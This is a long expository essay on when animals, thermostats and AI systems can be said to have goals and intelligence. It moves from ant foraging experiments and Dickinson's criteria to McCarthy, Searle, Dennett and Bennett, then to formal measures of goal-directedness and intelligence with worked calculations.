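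### Dickinson's two criteria

An experimenter can test both of Anthony Dickinson's criteria for goal-directed action in the stricter sense. The test with the rat and the disliked food applies his "goal criterion", which requires the action to be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. *Investigating habits* describes an early version in which the experimenter made rats dislike the food by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Rats with only moderate training then pressed the lever less.

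*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains two precautions in tests like this. The experimenter makes the food unattractive when the rat has no lever to press, and the lever delivers no food during the final test. The rat therefore can't just learn that pressing now has a nasty result, and has to remember which food the lever used to deliver and use what it now knows about that food. Long training can turn the action into a habit that continues even when the animal no longer wants the food, though many studies have failed to find this change.

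Of the two criteria, Okasha finds Dickinson's "instrumental criterion" too strict. It requires the action to be sensitive to whether it causes the outcome. Dickinson argues that rats meet both criteria.

Carruthers also thinks that the second criterion is too demanding. He points out that someone who wants a beer and remembers one in the fridge can walk to the kitchen without thinking of her walking as the cause of her getting the beer. Okasha similarly argues that reasoning of the form "if I did this, I would get that" takes more than acting from something like a belief and a desire. He would call an animal's behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no explanation without beliefs and desires is feasible. He admits that this is vague. It also depends on how ingenious people are at finding other explanations. The *Portia* spider's detours would have counted as goal-directed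 until somebody found the rule behind them.

Ants' best achievements are in finding places, which shows little about whether they understand what their actions cause. In *Advanced cognition in ants*, Czaczkes (2022) reports that experimenters have trained ants to drop off a surface to reach a reward, which ants seldom need to do in nature. But harvester ants couldn't learn to avoid a punishment by staying where they were. The first result suggests that ants can learn what an action leads to. To distinguish this from a habit, experimenters would have to make the reward no longer depend on dropping and see whether the ants stopped.

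### What ants expect of their food

Several experiments by Tomer Czaczkes and his collaborators are relevant to the first criterion. Wendt and colleagues let black garden ants make two trips to a drop of sugar water. The concentration varied between ants, from 0.1 to 2 moles of sucrose per litre (about 34 to 685 grams). On the third trip, every ant found a medium solution of 0.5 moles per litre. The experimenters recorded whether each ant drank steadily, paused but eventually filled up, or refused the solution.

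The stronger the food solution an ant was used to, the less readily she accepted the medium one. Ants used to the weakest solution accepted the medium one more readily than ants that had always received it, while ants used to the two strongest accepted it less readily.

Strong sugar might have dulled the ants' sense of taste, so Wendt and colleagues ran another experiment in which all the ants had the same training. The ants made eight trips, alternating between a weak and a strong sugar solution. Lemon scented one solution and the path to it, and rosemary scented the other solution and its path. On the ninth trip, the path carried one of the scents, but the food was unscented and of medium strength. Ants on the path that smelled of the strong food accepted the medium food less readily. When they later had to choose between the two scents, 87 per cent of the ants went towards the one paired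 with the strong food.

The effect on acceptance was small and only just statistically significant, though an assistant who didn't know what each ant had expected found it again from the videos. On the way home, ants that had expected strong food laid more trail marks than the other group, although the median in both groups was zero. This doesn't fit well with the idea that they valued the food less.

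An ant can also form an expectation about food without having visited it. In a third experiment, a forager passed sugar water to a nestmate inside the nest, and the experimenters then took the nestmate to a drop of medium sweetness. The sweeter the food she had received, the less readily she accepted the drop. A pheromone trail, which signals that other ants have found food, doesn't seem to have this effect. Oberhauser, Wendt and Czaczkes found in *Trail Pheromone Does Not Modulate Subjective Reward Evaluation in Lasius niger Ants* (2020) that a trail didn't change how the ants valued the food.

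Surprise may explain part of these results. Oberhauser and Czaczkes (2018, *Tasting the unexpected*) gave ants sugar water with one flavour on three visits, then changed the flavour but not the sweetness. The ants accepted the new flavour less readily and laid less pheromone. But surprise can't explain why ants used to weak food accepted medium food more readily than ants that had expected medium food.

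These experiments are good evidence that ants form expectations about food and compare the food they find with those expectations. They don't show that ants meet Dickinson's first criterion, because they measured how ants responded to a food on reaching it. To pass Dickinson's test, an animal must stop working for an outcome it no longer wants, and must do so before it encounters that outcome again.

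The marks that ants laid on the way *out* come closer to showing that they act on a goal. On the ninth trip, before tasting anything, ants on the path that smelled of strong food laid a median of 15 marks, compared with 2 for ants on the other path. Still, the scent might have triggered the marking directly, as a habit. To find out, experimenters could train ants on rich lemon-scented food, make lemon-scented food unpleasant inside the nest, and then return the ants to the lemon-scented path. If the ants laid fewer marks before reaching the end, this would be strong evidence that they were acting on the food's current value.

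*What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets* describes a similar test in another insect. A cricket's learned response was sensitive to a loss in the reward's value at first, but not after extended training, much as in rats. However, the crickets had learned that a signal predicts a reward, not that their own actions produce one. An insect can apparently anticipate an outcome at its current value, which is an important part of the first criterion but not all of it.

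Tool use provides a different kind of evidence. Czaczkes describes ants that find liquid food, leave to look for leaves or grains of soil, and drop these in to soak it up. The ant has to hold back from feeding and remember where the food is while she searches. Czaczkes thinks it reasonable to call this simple planning, but notes that a few rules would also produce the behaviour: an ant that finds liquid food remembers the place and looks for a tool, and an ant that finds a tool goes back. A different ant often carries the soaked tool home, so the first need not know how the task ends. Whether the ant plans is still disputed, but even the rules require her to remember a place and be guided by that memory while she is away.

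### Whose goal is the climb?

So far we have assumed that the forager is a single agent whose behaviour serves one set of interests. Okasha calls this property "unity of purpose". A person has it when her goals fit together reasonably well and her actions tend to further them. An organism has it when its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall end, passing on its genes. Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as an agent with a goal only when its traits are at least roughly unified in this way.

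The liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* breaks this unity. Every evening, an infected ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass, clamps her jaws on the tip and stays there. This makes a sheep more likely to eat her, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. Okasha says it is as if the ant were pursuing two incompatible goals. A biologist can't explain both her foraging and her climbing by what is good for the ant, because only the foraging helps her survive.

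The climb has a function for the fluke but not for the ant. Natural selection favoured flukes that make ants climb because those flukes reproduce more, while climbing harms the ant. We would have to reconsider this if spending the night on the grass turned out to protect the ant's relatives in the nest.

The tip of the grass is the infected ant's endpoint goal, because she is the one who gets there. Her response to interference would show how strongly she pursues it. If an experimenter put her back on the ground and she climbed another blade, the case for an endpoint goal would be stronger than if she wandered off.

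Something in the ant might represent the top of the grass, though the fluke surely doesn't represent a sheep. If the fluke works by producing a state that the ant's own nervous system uses to steer her, she could in a modest sense be trying to get to the top. Reaching the top would then be her goal, even though the function of the behaviour is to serve the fluke.

Workers and queens can also have conflicting interests. Male ants and bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so in many species a worker who has never mated can have sons. Any given gene in a worker has a one in two chance of being in her son, but only a one in four chance of being in a son of the queen, since the worker must have inherited it from the queen (one half) and the queen must also have passed it to him (one half). Other things being equal, a worker therefore passes on more of her genes through a son than through a brother.

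Her nestmates may be better off if she doesn't. The son of a full sister carries a given gene of theirs with a probability of 3/8, and the son of a half-sister with a probability of 1/8. If the queen has mated with k males who father equal shares of the workers, the average is

1/8 + 1/(4k),

which falls below the 1/4 for a brother once k is greater than two. This helps explain why honeybee workers, whose queens mate with many males, eat each other's eggs. Moffett and colleagues report that workers in some ant species suffer attacks, or even death, for laying eggs.

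The conflict over eggs differs from the conflict with the fluke because a worker who lays an egg may still have a single purpose, with everything she does serving the spread of her own genes. The colony lacks a single purpose, so "the colony's goal" becomes a less accurate description, but "the ant's goal" still applies. The queen and the worker can still share the goal of getting a seed to the nest, even if their interests conflict over whose sons it should feed.

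### Which attributions to take literally

The forager's goal is literally to reach the nest, if "goal" means the endpoint of her trip. Feeding the colony and helping relatives reproduce are literally functions of her behaviour, assuming the usual account of how foraging evolved. But saying that she *wants* to feed the colony or spread her genes is shorthand for those functions. Saying that she is working to keep the colony alive is looser shorthand, because natural selection favours survival only as a means to reproduction, and because her interests and the queen's can differ.

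Whether the ant wants to get home is disputed. Her navigation depends on inner states that stand for places and distances, and the sugar-water experiments show that other ants form expectations about food. Carruthers would count states like these as beliefs and desires if they combine in the right way. Dickinson would ask whether she would stop making the trip if she no longer valued its outcome, and the sugar-water experiments don't answer that.

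## When it is right to say that a system has a goal

The dispute over whether an ant wants to get home is partly about ants and partly about when it is right to say that a system wants something. The thermostat is a good place to start on the second question because nobody disputes how it works.

### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) considers it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. His example turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves the heating alone. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heating is on. He also holds that it doesn't understand the concept "too cold",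 because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language.

McCarthy holds that the beliefs we ascribe to a system should be reasonably consistent, arise from observation where possible, and combine with its goals to explain what it does. If two sets of beliefs explain the behaviour equally well, he prefers the smaller one, so he ascribes no beliefs to a stone.

He admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat to understand it, and that he makes the claim partly as a provocation. He expects ascribing beliefs to be most useful for systems whose structure we know less well. Even someone with a computer program's complete text may be unable to observe its current state, or to simulate it fast enough to predict its behaviour. It may be easier to diagnose a fault as a false belief, and then read only enough of the program to find what caused it.

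McCarthy gives an example from his own heating system. It was too hot upstairs. One hypothesis was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, and another was that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both were wrong, because a controller was trying to turn off the hot water but a valve had stuck. The hypotheses still identified which devices to check, and they would have been the same whether the thermostats contained metal strips or microchips. McCarthy points out that the beliefs we ascribe vary less across possible thermostats than the mechanisms do.

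A weakness of this ascription is that others fit the thermostat about as well. McCarthy mentions an alternative in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he isn't sure which version is better. He compares finding the right beliefs to breaking a cipher, where a solution that yields a sensible message is almost always the only one, unless the message is very short. A thermostat does so little that, as with a very short message, more than one solution can fit.

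### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought that attributing beliefs to thermostats would ruin the study of the mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) starts from the premise that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so he rejects any theory that implies otherwise. He asks whether a "hunk of metal on the wall" could have real beliefs, which could be true or false, strong or weak, nervous or dogmatic. He thinks we are speaking metaphorically when we say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature, because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

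Searle admits that he asserts this without argument, but he gives a reason for wanting a firm line between minds and everything else. If the line depended on the observer, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. And if thermostats, telephones and light switches all have beliefs, a theory of belief can't explain what is special about minds. He later called McCarthy's claim his favourite among exaggerated claims for computers, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints.

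McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never said all machines have beliefs, and that we should ascribe beliefs only when this is the best way to express what someone knows about a system. For example, we can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. The child already understands what it is to fool someone, and can use this to make a correct prediction. McCarthy also compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need a number system if we only dealt with empty sets and sets of one thing, but it would be a mistake to leave 0 and 1 out of the system we have.

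This is a good answer to the complaint that minds would be everywhere, since talk of beliefs adds nothing to our understanding of a light switch. But it doesn't provide the firm line Searle wants, because which description best expresses "someone's knowledge" depends on what that person knows.

Searle's objection is also mainly about beliefs. Someone could agree with him that a thermostat has no beliefs and still say that it has an endpoint goal, though not a represented one.

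### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett built a general account on the idea that ascribing beliefs is justified by its usefulness. The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* outlines three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance towards the weather when we apply the laws of physics to it. We take the design stance towards a computer when we expect it to do what its designers built it to do. We take the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent with goals and relevant beliefs, and expect it to act on them.

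Dennett calls anything we can usefully predict in this way an intentional system. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he thinks we can decide whether something qualifies without asking whether it *really* has beliefs.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples, including a falling stone and a game-playing computer. It is easier to predict the stone's path from Newton's laws than from the idea that it wants to reach the ground, because we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. For the computer, a goal is the more useful description. Part of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a network that simply turns board positions into moves. Describing this mechanism fully would require a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

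The thermostat falls between these cases. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes a mechanism, and "make sure the temperature is close to the setting" describes a goal. The two descriptions are about equally short and usually lead to the same predictions. But someone who knew only the goal might expect the thermostat to do something about an open window, so the goal description needs to add that the thermostat can only switch a heater on and off. With that addition, the goal description is no simpler than the mechanical one.

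### Bennett's requirement

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks that a goal explanation is false when a single mechanical rule covers the same cases. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he grants that a thermostat illustrates the right pattern: it "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will achieve this, and closes the switch. But the same cases fall under one mechanical rule, that the switch closes at 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens at 70, so he rejects the goal explanation.

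His requirement, which he calls the unity condition, is that a goal explanation must group cases that no single mechanism groups. An animal hunting for food may run, dig, climb, swim or keep still, and it may respond to sights, smells or sounds. In each case the animal had evidence that what it did would get it food, but a list of stimuli and muscle movements would not reveal this common feature. The goal explanation also lets us predict, for example, that the animal "will go after that rabbit somehow", which we could hardly predict from its chemistry.

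Bennett contrasts this with a chameleon catching a fly. He expects that if we discovered a simple causal link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement, we would say "so that's all it was" and stop talking about what the chameleon wanted.

Donald Davidson took Bennett's condition to mean that an animal could lose its goals when scientists discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, regardless of whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still be trying to catch them. Bennett sees little intuitive reason to credit the creature with a goal if one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement. But if many different kinds of stimulus trigger the movement, the creature meets his condition.

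By this standard, a harvester ant that carries off anything with the right smell probably isn't trying to remove corpses. A desert ant returning to her nest meets the standard better, because she uses the pattern of light in the sky, the number of strides she has taken and the view around the nest. These stimuli have little in common, but all of them are evidence of where the nest is. If she relied only on her running sum of distance and direction, she would be more like the thermostat.

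Bennett's condition is a matter of degree, and it is hard to say how many mechanisms an ant has. Someone could call its whole nervous system one mechanism. Bennett makes the question easier to answer by defining a single mechanism as one that links one sensory kind of input to one motor kind of output, allowing for small variations. His condition is also compatible with McCarthy's observation about thermostats. The description "keeps the room at 20 °C" covers both metal-strip and digital thermostats, which share no mechanism, so we can learn something about thermostats in general from it even if it adds nothing to our understanding of any one of them.

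### Agent or device: the calculation

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. A "device" description says directly how the system responds to its inputs, while an "agent" description says what goal it pursues, and works out its actions from that. Each kind of description gives some probability to the behaviour that we actually see. If we start out thinking that the two kinds are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

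P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent and M_device are the probabilities that the agent and device models give to the observed actions.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device model covers every way the triangle might react to the square in front of it and its own last move. The agent model has four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allows for some mistakes.

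In one test, the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues report the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction. The device model scores 18.16 and the agent model 11.31. Both probabilities are tiny, because any exact sequence of moves is unlikely, but what matters is their ratio:

M_agent / M_device = e^(18.16 − 11.31) = e^6.85 ≈ 940.

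The odds are therefore about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent, or a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the device model scores 18.01 and the agent model 37.48. The odds are now over 200 million to 1 in favour of a device, because a simple reaction explains the circles and none of the four goals does.

An agent doesn't have to be efficient. In another test the triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when it could have taken 36, and the odds still favour an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1. This balloon is hard to reach, so getting there at all is good evidence of a goal.

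The result can be misleading when neither model describes the system well. For a triangle that moves at random for 100 steps, the method gives a 92 per cent probability that it is a device. But the device model scores 141.64 and the agent model 144.11, where lower is better, and treating all four moves as equally likely would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6. The method compares only the device and agent models, so the high probability means that the device model fits slightly better than the agent model, even though both fit badly.

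The answers also depend on which goals we consider. Suppose there were 1,000 equally likely goals instead of four, and none of the new ones predicted the straight run well. The magenta goal would then start with a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1/4, and the odds in favour of an agent would fall from about 940:1 to about 4:1. But if we added the goal "keep going round this circuit", the circling triangle would probably look like an agent.

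The starting probabilities matter too. If we had thought beforehand that only one object in 1,000 was an agent, the straight run would leave us slightly less than 50 per cent sure that the triangle was an agent.

One example is a triangle that heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The device model scores 64.49, where lower is better. The agent model scores 92.14 if agents must keep the same goal throughout, so the triangle looks like a device. If agents can occasionally change goals, the agent model scores 30.30 and the triangle looks very much like an agent. The triangle's behaviour is the same in both calculations, but the second assumption seems much better for people, because they often change their minds.

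By this method, a thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "stay near 20 °C" predict nearly the same switching. Each observation changes the probabilities of M_agent and M_device by about the same factor, so the odds between them stay close to where they started however long we watch.

### Scoring a thermostat by maximum entropy

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare the goal description with random guessing instead of with a mechanical description. They choose something the system does as its possible decision and something in the world as its possible target, then ask how well we could predict the decisions by assuming they serve some goal involving the target.

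Maximum entropy goal-directedness measures how well a supposed goal predicts a system's behaviour. A system might pursue a goal well or badly, so the measure covers every level of success. For each level, the prediction is the most random behaviour that would achieve it (entropy is a measure of randomness). This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. The score is how much better the best of these predictions does than a random guess.

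Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is that it will do so with probability 0.8, and the score is

0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 − ln(1/2) ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

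We can score a simplified thermostat in the same way. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm half the time, and the thermostat must choose between "on" and "off". A working thermostat always makes the choice that brings the room closer to 20 °C, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A heating timer ignores the temperature, so it makes the right choice only half the time and scores 0. If we cut the thermostat's wires, it also scores 0, because a system can't be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. McCarthy would still say that this thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone repair it.

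Other results are less intuitive. A thermostat with its switch wired backwards also scores 0.69, because always doing the wrong thing makes it perfectly predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving such systems a negative score if a positive one seems wrong. A marble in a bowl is a harder case. If we treat the direction in which it rolls as its decision and the bottom of the bowl as its target, it also gets the maximum score. The measure therefore distinguishes a thermostat from a timer, but not from the marble that Nagel's conditions were meant to exclude.

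MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as the amount of evidence for a goal. This explains why it can be higher when there are more decisions to observe, and why easy goals get lower scores. When they enlarged a target area in a small simulated world, even perfect behaviour scored lower for that target. Many ways of behaving would have reached the larger target, so reaching it was weaker evidence of a goal.

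They also prove that if a system affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. For example, if carrying seeds helps the colony only by getting them into the nest, a forager's behaviour is at least as good evidence that she aims to get seeds into the nest as that she aims to feed the colony.

As with the agent-or-device calculation, the answer depends on what we decide to measure. Every system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, so we learn nothing from that score. If we fail to measure what a system is aiming at, the score may be too low. A thermostat's scores for the temperature of the room and the temperature of its sensor may be identical until something, such as a candle under the sensor, makes the two temperatures differ.

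### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score measures only how well a system fits the model we have chosen for it.

Their main argument is that it is unclear how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now, or be content to claim it and eat it later. We can test some of these possibilities by changing the cheese, but we can always describe the goal in more detail, and we can't work out from the mouse's behaviour how much detail is correct.

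They also argue that the maximum-entropy measure breaks down in some cases. If a mouse will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes, moving at random will get it there as well as anything else. But the measure then gives every mouse a score of 0, which seems right, because the mouse's movements are no evidence that it wants to reach the black hole. In another of their examples, two mice race for the same cheese, so the best move for each depends on what the other will do. The calculations quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows, but a measure can be hard to calculate and still be objective.

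The best reply to the main argument is that a measure can depend on our choices and still be right or wrong once we have made them. McCarthy makes a similar distinction between questions *within* a theory and the question of whether to accept the theory. He imagines two ski instructors who disagree about whether a student fell because he didn't bend his knees or because he put his weight on the wrong ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree on the first explanation. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing, even though it is only approximate.

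In the same way, once we fix the four balloons, the two models and the starting probabilities, anyone who says that the circling triangle is probably an agent has made a mistake. This also answers part of Searle's worry about hurricanes. An observer can't make a hurricane an intentional system just by treating it as one, because we would predict its path less well by assuming that it wants to reach the coast than by using physics.

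Our choice of description isn't arbitrary, since we can check which descriptions predict well in new situations. The candle example is a reason to describe the thermostat's goal in terms of the sensor's temperature rather than the room's. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment will leave us with exactly one description. They also accept these measures as practical tools, if people state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings. If "not objective" means only that the answer depends on stated assumptions, little disagreement remains.

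### Goals as inner states

Someone who dislikes this dependence on the observer can hold that a system has only the goals it represents. On this view, the marble has no goal, because nothing in it represents the bottom of the bowl. MacDermott and colleagues accept that looking inside a system might be a better way to identify its goals, and that the answer might be more reliable in new situations.

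Rajcic and Søgaard think that this approach fails too, partly because very different inner workings can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its weights. These programs did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights. But the weights determine what each network does, so they must contain information about the task in some form. The experiment shows that this information can be hard to find, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this may be partly because of the programs they used.

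They also describe a mouse searching for cheese that is aware only of searching for something yellow. They take this to show that a goal need not be completely encoded inside the animal. However, we can also say that the mouse's represented goal is something yellow, its endpoint goal is cheese, and the two happen to coincide.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what an inner state represents. Suppose the manufacturer misprinted a thermostat's dial, so that it holds the room at 18 °C when the dial reads 20. We could say that the dial's position represents 20 °C and the thermostat keeps missing its goal, or that it represents 18 °C and the label is wrong. The reason to give the first answer is that the manufacturer meant that position to be 20 °C, since nothing in the mechanism favours it.

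A desert ant's memory of a feeder is a stronger case. She formed it by walking to the feeder, and she later uses it to walk there again. If someone moves the feeder, we can say that her memory is wrong without relying on anyone's label. How she formed the memory and how she uses it are both facts about the ant, so states like this are the best support for Carruthers's claim that insects have beliefs and desires.

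If a system has a goal only when one of its states represents that goal, an ant walking home may not have one. She may only have to bring the running sum of her movements to zero, with no separate state that represents the nest. It would be odd if she had a goal while walking to the feeder but lost it when she turned round. We could say that zero represents the nest because of the part it plays in getting her there. But the position of a thermostat's contact plays a similar part in keeping a room warm, so it would then be hard to deny that the thermostat represents its goal too.

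## Whether reaching a goal makes a system intelligent

Someone can grant that a thermostat has a goal and still doubt that reaching it takes intelligence. Definitions of intelligence don't settle the matter. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) lists several that tie intelligence to achieving goals. A thermostat meets James Albus's definition, which requires a system to select actions that make success more likely in an uncertain environment, but it hardly meets Ben Goertzel's, which requires complex goals in complex environments.

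Molina also points out that success means something different in each task. If a thermostat misses its set point by half a degree and an ant misses her nest by half a metre, we can't tell which did better without a scale that covers both tasks.

### Counting bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed such a scale, which he called optimization power. We rank the possible outcomes by how well they satisfy the system's goal, then find the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome the system achieved. Its optimization power, in bits, is

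log₂(1 / fraction).

Each time the fraction halves, the system gains one bit.

Suppose a thermostat with a heater and a cooler keeps a room between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, and that without it the room would be equally likely to have any temperature from 0 to 32 °C. The one-degree band is 1/32 of that range, so the thermostat scores log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

We can score a homing ant in the same way. Suppose an ant that ignored her nest would be equally likely to end up anywhere within 10 m of it, and the entrance is a hole 2 cm across. The area within 10 m is a million times the area of the hole, so an ant that gets home scores about 20 bits.

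We cannot conclude from these scores that the ant is four times as intelligent as the thermostat, because a marble that rolls to the lowest of 32 equal patches in a bowl also scores 5 bits when compared with a marble placed at random. The score depends heavily on what the system is compared with. In a mild climate, where the room would stay between 16 and 24 °C anyway, the same thermostat would score only 3 bits.

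Optimization power also includes the physical advantages that McCarthy's definition of intelligence excludes. If the heater is so weak that the room stays at 15 °C, every temperature from 15 to 25 °C is at least as good as the result, and the score falls to log₂(32/10), or about 1.7 bits. A stronger heater would restore the other 3.3 bits without any change to the thermostat.

Yudkowsky described intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, so it depends not only on a system's optimization power but also on the resources it uses and the variety of problems it can solve.

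### Adding up many environments

Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence is about variety. It adds up a system's scores in every environment that a computer could simulate, within some technical limits:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the system's way of behaving, μ is an environment, and V is the system's expected score in that environment, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count more than complicated ones.

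As a toy case, suppose there are only six environments. One is a temperature-regulation task with K = 3, so its weight is 1/8. The other five are different tasks with K = 4, so each has a weight of 1/16. A thermostat that scores 1 on regulation and 0 on everything else gets 0.125 in total. A learner that scores 0.7 on all six tasks gets

0.7 × (1/8 + 5/16) ≈ 0.31.

The learner controls temperature less well than the thermostat, but its total is well over twice as high. The thermostat's total is still above zero, so it has a little intelligence even on a measure designed to reward breadth. Anyone who wants to say it has none must choose a threshold above zero.

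The weights are a weakness of the measure because they depend on the length of the shortest program, which varies with the programming language. Suppose regulation had a weight of 1/2 in another language and the other tasks had a weight of 1/64 each. The thermostat would get 0.5 and the learner about 0.40, reversing their order. Switching languages can change K by at most a fixed amount for all environments, but that is enough to matter in a small example like this one. There is also no general method for calculating K, so people can only approximate the measure.

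Nobody has scored an ant in this way. She would surely beat the thermostat on most reasonable lists of tasks, because she can return to her nest, revisit feeders and learn which scent leads to better food. But harvester ants couldn't learn to avoid a punishment by staying where they were, so an ant would also do badly on some simple tasks. We would also have to decide what counts as her score in each environment, which again raises the difficulty of identifying her goals.

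### Skill and learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a high score on a task can be weak evidence of intelligence, because a designer can produce any level of skill by building in the right responses or providing unlimited practice. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. A system counts as more intelligent if it started with less built-in knowledge, needed less experience, and faced tasks less like those it already knew.

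An ordinary thermostat has all its skill when it leaves the factory and gains none through use, so by Chollet's standard it has zero intelligence, however well it holds the temperature. A thermostat that learned what time its owners got up and began heating the house beforehand would have slightly more than zero.

The ant's most impressive skill, path integration, counts little towards intelligence because she inherits the mechanism, but she quickly stores new information in it. Ants could take the shortcut between feeders after ten training runs, and could choose between scents after four visits to each food. But even after dozens of trips, desert ants didn't learn a way home that wasn't the reverse of the way out. An ant seems to learn efficiently when the information fits a kind of memory she already has, such as a vector or a scent, and hardly at all when it doesn't. Since most of these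 experiments resemble foraging, they provide little evidence about how she would do on tasks unlike any in an ant's life.

Another approach is to list the abilities that intelligence requires. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, choose four: motivation, prediction, understanding of causality and learning from experience. They say motivation requires knowing the desired state and the current state. A thermostat has a setting and a reading, so it arguably passes this test, but it fails the other three. An ant learns and forms expectations about food. As with Dickinson's second criterion, it is unclear whether she understands what her actions cause.

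Ma and Narayanan add that survival is a hard enough goal to require intelligence. This is difficult to reconcile with their list. Bacteria survive in changing surroundings using many feedback loops, but it would be hard to show that a bacterium understands causality. Either these loops add up to more than they appear to, or an organism can survive without intelligence in their sense.

### How much of the world a system must model

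A thermostat doesn't predict anything, which raises the question of how demanding a goal must be before a system has to. In their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby presented a theorem that seems to imply that even simple regulation requires a model.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, something disturbs a system, a regulator responds, and the system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. They call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy. A room that is equally likely to be at any of four temperatures has an entropy of 2 bits, while a room that is always at the same temperature has an entropy of 0. They show that among the regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy, the simplest always respond to a given state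 of the system in the same way. The regulator's response is therefore a function of the system's state, and they call this function a model.

In this sense, a thermostat's model of a room can consist of two entries, "cold, so on" and "warm, so off". Most people would expect a model to contain much more, and the mathematician John Baez, among others, has questioned whether the proof supports the paper's title. The function can discard almost everything about the system. If the weather never changed and the best policy was to run the heater at a constant rate, a heater that ignored the room would count as a model of the room.

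Using entropy to define a good regulator is also odd. A device that held the room at exactly 5 °C would do as well as one that held it at exactly 20 °C, because both temperatures are perfectly predictable. And the theorem provides no reason to think a regulator can predict anything, since the regulator only has to respond consistently to the present state.

A more recent theorem, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), has a stronger conclusion but applies only to systems that can do much more. These agents can pursue many goals, each made up of steps to complete in order. One example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine by a series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth is the number of steps in it. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible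 agent.

They prove that anyone who knows how such an agent would act, given each goal, can work out approximately how its environment behaves. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, and we want to know how often this opens it. We give the robot a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can press a left-hand button and then have the door open on at most k of 50 pushes, or press a right-hand button and then have it open on more than k. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. If we raise k and the robot switches from the right-hand button to the left-hand one at about k = 35, we can infer from its choices alone that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

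If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7 and a perfect agent that can achieve goals of depth 51, the error is at most about 0.09. At depth 5,001, it is at most about 0.009. An agent that succeeds only half as often as possible must still contain a fairly good model if its goals are deep enough. For such an agent, the error at depth 51 is at most 0.13. Rare events are an exception, because the agent may know little about them and still do well.

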